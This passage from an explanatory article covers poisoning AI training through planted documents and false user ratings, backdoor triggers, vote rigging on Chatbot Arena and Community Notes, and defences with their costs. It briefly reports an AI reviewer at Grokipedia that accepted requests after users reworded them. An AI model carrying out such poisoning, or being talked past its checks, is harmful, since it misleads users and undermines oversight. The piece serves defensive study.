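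Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in the earlier stage of training, when a model learns from ordinary text. About 250 planted documents were enough to teach a model to write gibberish after a certain phrase, whether it had 600 million weights or 13 billion, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when they trained finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

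Unlike raters, these attackers had the advantage of writing the poisoned text themselves. The clean text also never contained the trigger phrase, so it didn't teach the model to respond differently to it. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the attack.

Both studies suggest that honest ratings help most when they concern the same subject as the false ones. Suppose a company trains on a million ratings, and 200 of them, or 0.02%, are false. If the false ratings are about the capital of France, and honest users have rated 5,000 answers on that subject, about 4% of the ratings on that subject are false. If the false ratings are about a small company, and honest users have rated only three answers about it, the share is 98.5%.

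Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes, has the same weakness. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that an attacker would need 3,127 votes to raise a model with about 48,000 votes by four places, but only 381 for a model with about 2,400. An attacker planting a falsehood can likewise choose a subject with few ratings. Fewer people will see it, but they may be the ones the attacker wants to reach, such as the small company's customers.

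### Limits on accounts and checks on their records

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings from each account count. The Chatbot Arena study gives a formula for what this does to an attacker's costs:

total cost = accounts needed × cost per account + ratings × cost per rating + preparation.

Without a limit on ratings per account, one account is enough, and the researchers estimated that an attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for preparation. To apply the formula to a chatbot, suppose an attacker wants to submit 200 false ratings on one subject and the developer counts at most five per account. The attacker then needs 40 accounts. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an account with a verified phone number costs about $3 a month, so 40 would cost about $120 for one month. That would discourage most pranksters, but not a business that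 wanted to discredit a competitor.

Fake accounts may also become cheaper. The Decoder quotes a warning from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, that AI will make it easier to create and run accounts at scale. Limits also affect honest users, because they discard useful ratings from the most active people, and a phone check excludes anyone who cannot or will not give a number.

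Checking each rater's record works well against pranksters, as Ju and colleagues found, but a careful attacker can build a good record first. In the Chatbot Arena study, software could identify attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking in these votes. The researchers could catch this second group by publishing a slightly altered ranking, but this made the ranking less accurate. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) also tested several defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones.

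A filter that compares raters with the majority can also remove an expert who is right when most people are wrong. A developer could instead compare ratings with answers that its own staff have checked. This takes staff time, but dishonest raters cannot change the standard by outnumbering everyone else.

### Agreement among people who usually disagree

Community Notes has a further defence against groups. It publishes a note only if people with different views find it helpful. Its software models each rating, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as

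rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning).

The software estimates all these numbers from past ratings, and a note's helpfulness must reach 0.40. Suppose the average and the rater's generosity add up to 0.3. Raters with a leaning of +1 all give a note 1, and raters with a leaning of −1 all give it 0. The numbers fit if the note's leaning is 0.5 and its helpfulness is 0.2, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. The note stays hidden, although half the raters liked it. If both sides give it 1, its leaning is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.7, so it can appear. (X's real calculation also lowers the score of notes with few ratings.)

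However, the software infers people's leanings from how they have rated other notes. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, showed in simulations that one attacker could make several accounts appear to have different leanings and then use them all to support the same note. For 7% to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores, fewer than ten such ratings could lift the note over the threshold, at about $30 a note. This estimate doesn't account for X's other checks for abuse.

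X has since added a defence. It asks randomly selected contributors to rate particular notes and calculates a separate score from their ratings. If this score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, the note stays hidden. If each of an attacker's accounts had a 1% chance of selection, the attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost to about $3,000.

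A chatbot company could use the same idea. The person who rates an answer now is usually the one who wrote the question, so an attacker can control both. Asking randomly chosen people to rate the same answer would prevent this. But the company would need permission to show them a private conversation, and few of them could judge a claim about an obscure subject. People who usually disagree can also share a mistaken belief.

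Requiring agreement also delays good corrections. X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Laprevotte proposes also publishing a note when the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that for five notes X published earlier. On past data, X would have published 39% more notes under this rule. The share of targeted notes that one established account could block would have fallen from 24.4% to 5.6%, but the share that five accounts could promote would have risen from 4.0% to 17.7%. Likewise, a rule that makes a chatbot's true answers harder to suppress may make false ones easier to plant.

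### Can a rating scheme make honesty pay?

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payments that encourage raters to give honest opinions when nobody can immediately check the right answer. In peer prediction, a rater earns more if their rating helps predict another person's opinion of the same answer. Bayesian truth serum also asks raters to guess how others will vote, and rewards opinions that turn out to be more common than raters expected. If raters expect 10% to call an answer wrong and 30% do, those who called it wrong earn a bonus.

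These payments can work for hired annotators, but they require several people to rate the same answer, and most chatbot answers have only one reader. A group of raters can also agree on its ratings in advance. An attacker who expects to profit from a planted falsehood may not care about losing a small bonus.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues looked for a method that does not need payments. They call a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by lying. They proved that, in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can do almost unlimited damage to one existing method. But with k raters, a fully strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. They proved this limit using a classic voting result, which implies that such a method must either always follow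 the same person or always choose between the same two options.

Their compromise is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median, or middle value, of the estimates. Suppose five people want a chatbot's formality to be 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7. The average is 5.4 and the median is 5. If the last person claims to want 100, the average jumps to 24, but the median is still 5. Under certain assumptions, raters have little to gain from lying, and even less as the amount of data grows.

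The method assumes that each rater judges a set of examples chosen in advance, but chatbot users choose their own questions. It also requires a majority of honest raters. If 40 fake accounts and three honest people rate answers about the same small company, the attacker controls the median rating.

### Checking factual changes before release

On subjects with few honest ratings, the developer has to check whether the claims in the answers are true. The ratings show where to look, since retraining does not produce a list of the facts that changed. Before training, software could pick out approved answers that contain factual claims and search for a source for each claim. A person would then read any answer with a claim for which the software found no source.

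One person would need about 333 hours to review 10,000 such answers at two minutes each. An AI reviewer would be faster, but the one Grokipedia uses accepted some requests after users reworded them. It would take less work to use public ratings only for tone and format, and to train the model's factual knowledge on checked sources. The developer would then lose some honest corrections, including those from users who know more than its reviewers.

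The developer should run a second check after training. It could ask the old and new models plain questions about the claims that users had approved, and have a person examine the answers that changed. The questions should include both multiple-choice and open-ended ones, because the false facts in Hillel and colleagues' experiments appeared mainly on multiple-choice questions. For code, a security scanner could compare programs written by the two models.

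If a planted claim gets into the model, the developer can restore the older version, remove the ratings from the accounts responsible and train again. This requires a record of which ratings went into each version.
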